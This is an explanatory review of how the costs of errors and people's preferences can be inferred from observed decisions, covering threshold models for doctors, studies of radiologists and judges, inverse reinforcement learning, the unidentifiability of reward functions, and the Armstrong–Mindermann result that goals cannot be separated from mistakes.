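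If the observer does not know which evidence the doctor ignores, it must infer the doctor's method and costs together. The number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions. This case also requires a smoothness assumption. Roughly, if a rival explanation such as "the doctor ignores the ECG" can almost reproduce the doctor's decisions at the true cost ratio, it must also come close to reproducing the decisions the doctor would have made at other ratios. Laidlaw and Russell admit that this assumption is not very intuitive, and they give an example in which it fails and the costs cannot be recovered.

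Both theorems allow the doctor to use too little evidence or weigh it badly, but require the doctor to then choose the cutoff that is best for their own costs. The doctor who sees 20% as 30% does not do this, so neither theorem applies. Laidlaw and Russell show that assuming only that the doctor comes close to minimizing expected cost leaves the ratio undetermined, even with unlimited data. They also note that people may not minimize expected cost at all, as in prospect theory, a model of choice from behavioral economics. Inferring the ratio is much harder for an observer who has no idea how the doctor goes wrong.

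### Radiologists and missed pneumonia

Hospital records don't provide all the data these theorems assume. Nobody records the probability that a doctor had in mind, and treatment often hides whether the patient was ill to begin with. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) dealt with both problems in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a study of emergency chest X-rays at US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. Their main sample has 4,663,840 cases and 3,199 radiologists.

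Patients diagnosed with pneumonia usually get antibiotics, and it is then often impossible to tell whether they really had pneumonia. The researchers therefore could not count false positives directly. They counted a false negative when a patient left without a diagnosis and received one within the next ten days.

X-rays usually go to whichever radiologist is on call, so after adjusting for time and place, different radiologists should see similar patients. Yet their results differed widely. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of missed-case rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

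Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. If the radiologists had differed only in how much they feared missing a case, those who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer cases. The radiologists who diagnosed more must therefore have been worse at telling who had pneumonia, so a higher diagnosis rate is not enough to show that a radiologist is more afraid of missing a case.

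The researchers used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to separate skill from preference. The curve plots the share of ill patients a radiologist correctly diagnoses against the share of healthy patients wrongly diagnosed as ill. Each radiologist can move along a curve by diagnosing pneumonia more or less readily, and a more skilled radiologist has a higher curve. The slope at the chosen point and the prevalence of pneumonia together determine how many extra false alarms the radiologist would have to accept to catch one more case. If that number is seven, a radiologist who is content to stay at that point treats a missed case as seven times as bad as a false alarm.

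Each radiologist provides only one point, and many curves could pass through it. Chan and colleagues therefore assumed a particular statistical relationship between what a radiologist perceives and the patient's true condition. Under that assumption, only one curve passes through each point, so the point determines both the radiologist's skill and the curve's slope at that point.

On average, the radiologists behaved as if a missed case were 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, which implies a decision threshold of about 13%. The ratio ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th, which implies thresholds from about 15% down to about 11%. These ratios are well below the 99 in Autor and colleagues' X-ray experiments.

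Differences in skill had larger effects than differences in the cost ratio. In simulations, giving every radiologist the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in missed cases by 78%. Giving them all the same cost ratio reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on the variation in missed cases. With a cost ratio near 7, a less skilled radiologist usually has good reason to diagnose more patients. An observer who assumed equal skill would mistake this for a stronger dislike of missing cases.

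The main results held up when the researchers used only the 44 hospital groups where assignment looked closest to random. But the estimate of 6.71 still depends on assumptions about beliefs, including that radiologists know how skilled they are. Radiologists who underestimate their skill will usually diagnose too many patients, which makes the estimated cost ratio too high. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such mistaken beliefs would be indistinguishable from what they call preferences. The same problem arises with the doctor who sees 20% as 30%, and it remains here even with data on almost five million decisions.

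### Judges whose beliefs may be wrong

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks what an observer can learn without assuming that the decision maker's beliefs are accurate. He studies New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. During the period the data cover, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. A false positive is detaining someone who would have appeared, and a false negative is releasing someone who then fails to appear.

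Rambachan proves that if the costs a judge assigns to errors may differ for every kind of defendant, almost any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant and detains a low-risk one might think it worse to detain the first. To detect inaccurate beliefs, an observer has to assume that some characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, affect the judge's estimate of risk but not the costs.

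The observer also needs to know something about how often the defendants whom the judge detained would have failed to appear, which nobody can see. Near-random assignment helps because it gives different judges similar groups of defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of such a group, and 15% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. Even if the remaining 10% would all have failed to appear, the rate for the group is at most 25%. Now suppose a stricter judge releases 60% of a similar group, and 9% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. The detained defendants who would have failed to appear then make up at most 16% of the group (25% minus 9%). Since this judge detained 40% of the group, at most 40% of the detained defendants would have failed to appear.

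If the same judge releases people from another group in which 50% fail to appear, no cost ratio justifies both that decision and the detention of the first group, provided that the costs are the same for both groups. Releasing the second group implies a detention threshold of at least 50%, while detaining the first implies a threshold of at most 40%. Extra information from the courtroom could not justify both decisions either, because the calculation already uses how often defendants failed to appear, or the most often they could have.

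Rambachan looked for such contradictions among the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. Together they heard 243,118. A machine learning model trained on other judges' cases sorted the defendants by risk. After a correction for the number of tests, at least 20% of the judges made decisions that no cost ratio could explain, even if the ratio could vary with the defendant's race and age. When it could vary with race and whether the charge was a felony, the figure was 32%.

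The data also partly show how these judges went wrong. If the costs are the same for two groups of defendants, dividing one group's apparent cost ratio by the other's cancels R and leaves a comparison of the two values of k. Rambachan found that the judges' beliefs varied too little between the safest and the riskiest defendants. In an example from the paper, the true risks for two groups are 80% and 20%, but the judge believes they are 67% and 33%. The true odds differ by a factor of 16, but the believed odds differ only by a factor of 4. Beliefs of 75% and 43% would also give a factor of 4, so the comparison shows that the judge underreacts to differences in risk but doesn't identify the judge's beliefs or R.

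The conclusion depends on which characteristics are assumed to affect the costs. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) notes that a judge might learn in the courtroom that a defendant is married and consider detention more harmful for that reason. If such defendants were also more likely to miss court, a judge with accurate beliefs could appear to make mistakes. The data also predate a major 2019 reform of the city's pretrial system.

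Finding that a judge's decisions fit no cost ratio does not show which ratio the judge should have used. To compare the judges with an algorithm, Rambachan had to weigh detention against missed court dates, and the paper tries a range of weights. Using the algorithm only for the safest and riskiest defendants, where the mistakes occurred, did at least as well as the judges throughout that range. Using it for every defendant did better than the judges under some weights and up to 25% worse under others.

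### What an inferred ratio describes

Economists call the preference that best explains a person's choices a revealed preference, as distinct from the one the person states. An inferred cost ratio summarizes what a person did under particular conditions. It does not necessarily show what the person really wants, so the term "revealed" can be misleading.

Those conditions can include a full ward, a recent lawsuit or a manager who counts referrals. Chan and colleagues include outside incentives in their definition of preferences because they cannot separate the two in their data. If a hospital changed its incentives, the estimated ratio might therefore change the following year, even if everyone's view of how bad pneumonia is stayed the same. They also describe the diagnosis as a joint decision by the radiologist and the physician who ordered the X-ray, so 6.71 may not be any one person's ratio.

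People may also reject their own ratio when they see it. Laidlaw and Russell suggest applying the method separately to different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. If a doctor treats insured patients once their risk reaches 20% but uninsured patients only at 35%, the inferred ratios are 4 and about 1.9. The doctor might have mistaken beliefs about who gets ill, or might give less weight to missed cases among the uninsured. Few doctors would defend giving those cases less weight, but a system that adopted the two ratios would do so consistently. Laidlaw and Russell warn that systems trained on human decisions could reproduce racism and sexism in this way.

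They also propose comparing doctors' inferred ratios with the trade-offs in official treatment guidelines, which requires only a description of the doctors' choices. If the two differed, the hospital would have a reason to ask whether the doctors or the guidelines should change. Researchers can describe a language model's choices in the same way, regardless of its answers to direct questions about costs.

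The radiologist's decisions may not reflect the patient's view at all. One patient might accept ten unnecessary courses of antibiotics to avoid one untreated pneumonia, while another who reacts badly to antibiotics might accept only two. If the radiologist applies a ratio of 6.71 to both, the difference between them won't appear in the records.

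## Inferring goals from behaviour over time

Much of what people do makes sense only as part of a longer course of action, unlike a radiologist's verdict on one X-ray, which can be understood on its own. A hospital porter who leaves a ward where a patient is waiting may be going to get that patient's medicine. Someone who judged each step separately would misread the porter's leaving.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual method for interpreting such behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, it starts from a policy and searches for a reward function that would explain that policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formally introduced the problem. A learned reward function could include the costs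 of errors by assigning a value to spilling the medicine or arriving too late.

Suppose for now that the porter is either fully rational or makes random mistakes in a pattern that the observer knows. Even then, much about the porter's goals remains uncertain, and inferring them is harder if the observer does not know the pattern.

### States, actions and discounting

The porter's situation at any moment is a state, such as being at the desk. In each state the porter chooses an action, and transition probabilities give the chance of each action leading to each next state. A discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps from now counts for γ^t times its full value. Together with the reward function, these elements make up a Markov decision process.

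Suppose the porter starts at the desk and can walk to the ward either directly or through the pharmacy. Going to the pharmacy gives a reward of −1 for the effort. Arriving at the ward ends the task and gives a reward of 5 without the medicine or 8 with it. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the direct route is worth 5 and the route through the pharmacy is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, so a rational porter fetches the medicine.

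A reward function explains a policy if no other policy would earn a higher expected discounted total, so the explanation depends on the discount factor γ. If γ were 0.5, the pharmacy route would be worth only −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3, and the same porter would go straight to the ward. An observer who sees a porter skip the pharmacy therefore needs to know γ to tell whether the porter is impatient or indifferent to the medicine. Most methods assume that γ and the transition probabilities are known.

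### Why a reward of zero always fits

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions explain a given policy. The idea is easiest to see with two places. Suppose a porter can spend each minute in the ward or the storeroom, and always goes to the ward and stays there. Let R_w and R_s be the rewards for a minute in each place, and V_w and V_s the long-run values of starting there. Since the porter will be in the ward from the next minute on,

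V_w = R_w + γV_w and V_s = R_s + γV_w.

The policy is optimal if going to the ward next is at least as good as going to the storeroom, that is, if V_w ≥ V_s. Subtracting one equation from the other reduces this to R_w ≥ R_s. Rewards of 1 for the ward and 0 for the storeroom satisfy this condition, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for any number of states. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

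(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π contains the transition probabilities under the person's policy, P_a contains those for taking action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, no other action leads on average to more valuable states than the person's action does.

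If R is zero everywhere, every long-run value is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. A porter who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so anything the porter does is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no number of further observations can rule out zero reward as an explanation.

### Choosing among the candidates

Many reward functions fit the porter's behavior, including one under which the porter cares about nothing, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among them. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one that maximizes the total margin by which the observed actions beat the alternatives, minus a penalty for large rewards. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is small, this rule assigns 1 to the ward and 0 to the storeroom, although values of 0.6 and 0.5 would fit the porter's behavior equally well. The rule assumes that people usually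 have strong reasons for what they do.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced a maximum-margin method for learning tasks such as highway driving. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided with another or is in the middle lane. The algorithm starts a list of policies with an arbitrary one. It then finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It repeats this until no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage over every policy on the list.

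At that point the algorithm can mix the listed policies so that the discounted total of each feature nearly matches the expert's. A driver who nearly matches the expert on features such as collisions and lane changes must score nearly the same under any weights, including the true ones. The learner can therefore perform about as well as the expert without identifying the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the true reward function. A car trained this way could avoid collisions as well as the expert does and still have a very inaccurate estimate of how bad a collision is.

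Maximum-margin methods run into difficulty when the expert makes mistakes, because there may be no sensible reward function that makes the expert's behavior clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat behavior as random, with better routes more likely. Many probability distributions over routes would match the observed features, and they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to particular routes no more than the data require. When actions have predictable results, this gives

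probability of a route = e^(total reward of the route) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the porter's two routes have totals of 6.2 and 5, the porter takes the better one about 77% of the time. A reward of zero everywhere would make the two routes equally likely, so under this model an observer who sees a 77–23 split can reject it. The porter's occasional mistakes also show how much better the pharmacy route is, which perfectly rational behavior would hide.

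Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and learned one set of weights for all the drivers. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for assuming that drivers take the fastest route.

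Those figures measure how well the weights predict routes. The drivers did not check the weights, and a concern missing from the 22 features could have affected their weights. The 2008 method also assumes that chance events have little effect on what people do. A later version, maximum causal entropy, accounts for people choosing before they know how chance events will turn out. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of the problem in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

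### What rational behavior leaves open

Some of the remaining ambiguity does not matter. As with a cost matrix, multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes only the unit. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every state also makes no difference, because the person receives it whatever happens. Amin and Singh treat rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as two ways of writing the same preferences. Neither change would affect a cost ratio, which compares two losses.

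Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the porter's case, if the pharmacy has a potential of 10, the desk and ward each have a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9, the rewards change as follows.

| Move | Original reward R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | New reward R′ |
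|---|---|---|---|
| Desk to ward | 5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 5 |
| Desk to pharmacy | −1 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 8 |
| Pharmacy to ward | 8 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −2 |

Under R′, the direct route is still worth 5 and the pharmacy route is still worth 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 6.2. The porter gains a bonus of 9 on entering the pharmacy and loses 10 on leaving it one step later, when 10 counts for only 9. The same cancellation happens along any route, leaving only a term for the starting state, which is the same for every route. No behavior in this setting can therefore distinguish R from R′. Yet someone who read R′ as a description of the porter's values would conclude that the porter enjoys visiting the pharmacy and dislikes bringing patients their medicine.

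Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, determined exactly how much ambiguity about the reward function each kind of behavior leaves. If people are noisily rational in one of the two standard ways, their complete policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and one further change, which shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Perfectly rational behavior leaves more ambiguity, because the reward function can also change in any way that keeps the same actions optimal. For example, a perfectly rational porter would take the same route if delivering the medicine were worth 80 instead of 8.

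### Situations that a person never faces

Observing a person's behaviour reveals little about the rewards in states that the person never enters. Skalse and colleagues show that, when the person is perfectly rational, these rewards could have any values that don't make entering those states attractive enough to change what the person does. This seriously limits what an observer can learn about how bad rare and terrible errors are, because careful people avoid them.

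Suppose a hospital porter can take a quick route to the ward that is worth 1 unit more than the slow route but carries a 1% risk of knocking over a patient. A rational porter who always takes the slow route must put the cost of an accident at 100 units or more, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. The cost could also be 1,000 or a million, and watching the porter take the slow route for another ten years would not narrow the range. If the porter takes the quick route at night, when the risk is only 0.1%, the porter must put the cost at no more than 1,000. As with doctors' decisions about treatment, the useful evidence comes from choices between options that are close in value.

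A noisily rational porter avoids this problem in theory by eventually trying every action, but the wait could be very long. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the porter would take a route worth 20 less than the usual one about once for every 485 million usual trips, and a route worth 30 less about once for every 10 trillion. An observer with records of a million trips would probably see neither route, and so could not tell which was worse.

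### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. A robot porter that works in the same hospital with the same discount factor would take the best route whether it used R or R′. Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment the data came from.

A robot that cannot find the best policy may need to know how the other policies compare. Two reward functions can agree on the best policy but disagree about which of the others are mildly inconvenient and which are disastrous. Noisily rational behavior reveals how all policies rank in the original environment, while perfectly rational behavior usually reveals only which are best.

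The ambiguity can cause failure when conditions change. If the robot's designers set γ to 0.5, the direct route is better under the original rewards, by 5 to 3. But the bonus and later deduction in R′ cancel only at the discount factor used to construct them. At the new γ, R′ values the pharmacy route at 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 7, so the robot wrongly chooses the pharmacy route.

A change in the transition probabilities can be worse. Suppose the quick route ends in an accident one time in ten, a smooth arrival is worth 5, and an accident is worth −20. The average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5. A reward function that gives 0 for a smooth arrival and 25 for an accident has the same average, so it predicts the same behavior. In a crowded hospital where half of the quick trips end in an accident, the true value of the route falls to −7.5, but under the second reward function it rises to 12.5, so a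 robot using that function would seek out the crowd.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on an action's outcome, the learned reward function is essentially unconstrained wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that even a tiny difference removes any guarantee, because the reward functions that fit the data include extreme ones. For example, valuing an accident at 2,252.5 and a smooth arrival at −247.5 also gives an average of 2.5, but each extra percentage point of risk then raises the route's estimated value by 25.

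These are worst cases. A learning algorithm biased towards small or simple rewards might never produce a reward function that rewards accidents, and any sensible engineer would reject one. But the engineer would be using knowledge of what people dislike that did not come from watching the porter.

### Watching the same person in several environments

Observing people under varied conditions removes some of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Another square, y, might be worthless, or it might be moderately valuable and happen to lie on a convenient path to x. Moving the walls can help distinguish these possibilities. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If the discount factor γ were 0.8 and no other square mattered, y would be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what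 x is worth.

An observer with complete control over the environment could measure every reward. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. For each remaining state, it then lets the agent either stay there or accept a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. If the agent switches when the gamble has a 30% chance of the worst state, the remaining state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). This is the threshold method for single decisions, except that the observer sets the probabilities. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error the observer will tolerate.

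Real observers have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which the observer could only build walls, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value still averaged more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible worked better. But for error costs, the most informative experiment would expose someone to a real chance of the worst outcome, which no hospital would arrange. A simulator avoids the danger, but people may take risks in it that they would not take on a ward.

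Another way to get variety is to let the machine work and correct its mistakes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that performs a sequence of tasks for a person. Whenever the agent acts worse than the person would have, the person demonstrates what to do, and the agent aims to keep the number of these mistakes small. Every mistake counts equally, so an agent could do well on this measure and still make a disastrous one.

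*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tests whether household robots can carry preferences from one setting to another. Its benchmark has 5,000 simulated cases built around 290 preferences, such as filling a cup only halfway or keeping perishable food in the fridge. The robot sees three recordings of past behavior across several tasks and scenes, then receives an incomplete instruction in a new scene. The recordings fit more than one habit, so the robot has to work out which one is relevant to the new task.

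### When the model of behavior is slightly wrong

All these methods need a behavioral model, a rule that connects what people want to what they do. No such rule will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the rule causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate find that misjudging how noisy a person's choices are does little damage, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. If an observer uses one common model and needs only the best policy, it can even be wrong about the pattern of mistakes, as long as the person takes the best actions more often than the others. By contrast, a model that assumes perfect rationality is not robust to any errors.

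An error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can be much more harmful. Suppose the porter's γ is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The observer will treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping at 0.89. If the pharmacy has a potential of 10,000 in that shaping, the two functions' values for the pharmacy route differ by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 at the true discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error in γ, the inferred reward function can be nearly unrelated to the true one. They add that considerable evidence suggests people do not discount at a constant rate.

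Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in behavior can reverse the inferred preferences. Under the maximum-entropy formula, a porter who values the pharmacy route 0.001 more than the direct one takes it 50.025% of the time, and one who values it 0.001 less takes it 49.975% of the time, so porters with opposite preferences behave almost identically. The proof depends on people who are nearly indifferent between all outcomes, which limits how worrying this result is. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that reward functions this close to indifference are unlikely and suggest excluding them.

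Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too can construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they also identify assumptions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. If those assumptions hold, more accurate models of human behavior will produce better estimates of what people want. This is compatible with the worst-case results because the assumptions exclude the worst case. A designer would still need evidence that the assumptions hold for the errors that matter most, and for rare disasters there is little behavior to check them against.

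### Preferences visible in the state of the world

People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice do anything. But she has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

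This evidence can be strong. Suppose someone who did not care about the vase would have a 30% chance of breaking it each day, and someone who did care would have a 1% chance. The probability that the vase survives ten days would be about 3% in the first case and 90% in the second, so an intact vase is about 32 times as likely if Alice cares. The carpet's condition is much weaker evidence, because it would look much the same whatever Alice thought of it.

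The algorithm applies this reasoning to whole reward functions. For each candidate, it considers what a noisily rational Alice might have done in the past and calculates how likely her actions were to lead to the present state. It then looks for the reward function that makes the present state most likely, taking into account how plausible each function was beforehand, and combines it with the robot's instructions. In a small simulated room, the robot walked around the vase.

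Simpler methods also saved the vase by penalizing change, but they did not distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. In another test, a toy train ran on batteries, and one of the two batteries was already gone. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so the robot put the remaining battery in the train. The algorithm also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting to use a battery and wanting to get rid of it leave almost the same evidence.

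The method needs strong assumptions. The robot must know how the world works to tell which features of a room are due to Alice. The researchers also wrote the list of relevant features by hand, including the number of broken vases, and the robot needs a rough idea of how long Alice has been there. When it assumed too long a period, it still tended to learn what to avoid, but it underestimated how much Alice wanted things done. For example, if it assumes that Alice had 100 chances to pick apples and finds only two in the basket, it infers that she has little interest in apples. The researchers also had to tune how much weight the robot gives to its instructions relative to the inferred preferences. That weight determines how large a detour the robot will take to avoid breaking the vase, and the robot cannot infer it from the state of the room.

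An intact object is evidence of a preference only if somebody could easily have broken it. When Shah and colleagues put the vase far from any path Alice would have taken, the algorithm inferred almost no preference about it, and the robot walked straight through it. The robot did better when the algorithm was not given Alice's starting position, because it then accounted for possible pasts in which she would have had to step around the vase.

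The same limitation applies to things that nobody has had to protect. People need oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of what they have done, so the algorithm would not infer that they want to keep it. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for a household robot but could become important for more capable AI systems.

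## Telling a person's mistakes from their preferences

A chess player moves her queen to a square where a pawn can take it, and she loses the game. She may have wanted to win and overlooked the pawn, which is what most people watching would say. She may have wanted to lose, perhaps to cheer up a child, in which case it was a good move. Or she may not have cared about the result.

The methods described so far choose between these explanations by assuming that people are rational, or that they make random mistakes in a known pattern. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and an observer seldom knows the pattern in advance. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a machine cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes using behavior alone, however much data it has, and argues that preferring simple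 explanations does not solve the problem.

### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes everything that affects how a person acts on what they want, such as skill, foresight, false beliefs and bad habits. The person's policy is π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has to infer p and R from it, but any pair that produces π is compatible with what the observer sees.

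The paper makes the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. For the chess player, this would be a list of her replies to every position she could face. Watching her play would then add no evidence.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function and any policy π, we can choose a planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) that returns π whatever reward function it is given. A chess player who wins nine games in ten may want to win, or she may want to lose and be very bad at losing. She might even care only about stamps and play chess in a way that has nothing to do with them.

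The doctor who sees a true risk of 20% as 30% was a mild case of this problem. The planner was a single number, k, the reward function was a single cost ratio, and the doctor's decisions revealed only their product. When the planner can be anything, decisions reveal nothing about the reward function. Observing behavior in more environments removes much of the ambiguity about a rational agent's reward function, but it does not help here, because the policy already specifies what the person does in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of Hume's point about "is" and "ought".

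### How badly a machine could go wrong

Suppose a machine has to act for the chess player without knowing her reward function. Its regret is how much worse its policy does than the best one, measured by what she really wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) showed that a machine with an arbitrarily distorted reward signal cannot guarantee a regret below half of the largest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to a machine that learns from behavior.

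The proof uses the fact that if R is a candidate reward function, so is −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest total rewards that any policy can earn under R, and let v be the total that the machine's policy earns. If R is the true reward function, the machine's regret is M − v. If −R is the true one, every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the machine earns −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one must be (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound.

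Suppose that in chess a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1 to a person who wants to win, with the signs reversed if she wants to lose. Suppose also that the machine is strong enough to bring about any result. Its regret from winning is 0 if she wants to win and 2 if she wants to lose. Its regret from drawing is 1 in both cases, and no other policy has a lower maximum regret.

This bound describes only the worst case. If there were a 99% chance that she wanted to win, playing to win would have an expected regret of 0.02. But both explanations predict the same behavior, so the 99% has to come from the observer's prior, which is the probability the observer gives each explanation before seeing any evidence.

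### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists can always invent many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. "She wants to win but overlooks pawns" sounds as if it needs a shorter program than "she wants to lose but keeps failing". They give three absurd explanations that are also short:

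| Pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows the person's policy, whatever the reward function |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Under the indifferent pair, the chess player has no preferences and moves by rote. Under the greedy pair, she wants to make exactly the moves she makes, so losing the queen was not a mistake. Under the anti-greedy pair, she hates every move she makes.

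A program can produce the policy by taking the shortest compatible pair and applying its planner to its reward function, so the policy doesn't need a much longer program than that pair does. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. The greedy reward function, for example, only has to run the policy and check whether an action matches. Each of the three pairs is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair.

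Negating the reward function adds even less to the program's length. The policy stays the same if the reward function gets a minus sign and the planner reverses the sign again before it starts. If the player actually wants to win and plans fairly well, the negated explanation is that she wants to lose and plans fairly well for the opposite of what she wants. The two programs are about equally long, but a machine that used the negated one would help her lose.

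These claims depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every rival pair takes millions of characters. Switching between any two given languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and researchers haven't agreed on what makes a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing both signs. They count a language as reasonable if the constructions above, which combine these operations, add no more than a small constant, c, to a program's length.

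| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function is compatible with every policy | Proved |
| Worst-case regret is at least half the maximum | Proved |
| The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are within c of the shortest compatible pair | Proved for reasonable languages |
| Negating a pair changes its length by at most c | Proved for reasonable languages |
| The pair that people would consider sensible is well above the minimum length | Conjectured |

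The conjecture matters because a small difference in length can make a large difference in probability. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, so an explanation that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. If the sensible pair were the shortest and each absurd pair were 20 bits longer, Occam's razor would pick out the sensible pair.

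Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to think that the sensible pair is longer. The first is that it has to describe people's biases in great detail. One such bias is anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs contain no such detail, because they treat every action as perfect or every action as the worst possible.

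The second reason is that people disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of a famous decision puzzle changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. A pair that captured one person's judgments would therefore include facts about the person making them as well as the person being judged. The third reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

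None of these reasons is a proof. One referee for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, considered the corresponding assumption in an earlier draft unjustified, but later found the explanation for it convincing. The referee also thought that the regret bound added little to Everitt and colleagues' work and that the argument about simplicity was the paper's main contribution.

Machine learning engineers usually encourage simplicity through regularization, which penalizes complicated models during training. The proof does not directly cover regularization, but Rohin Shah, introducing an informal version of the argument by Armstrong, regards it as suggestive evidence that regularization would not be enough either.

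### Could the sensible explanation be the shortest?

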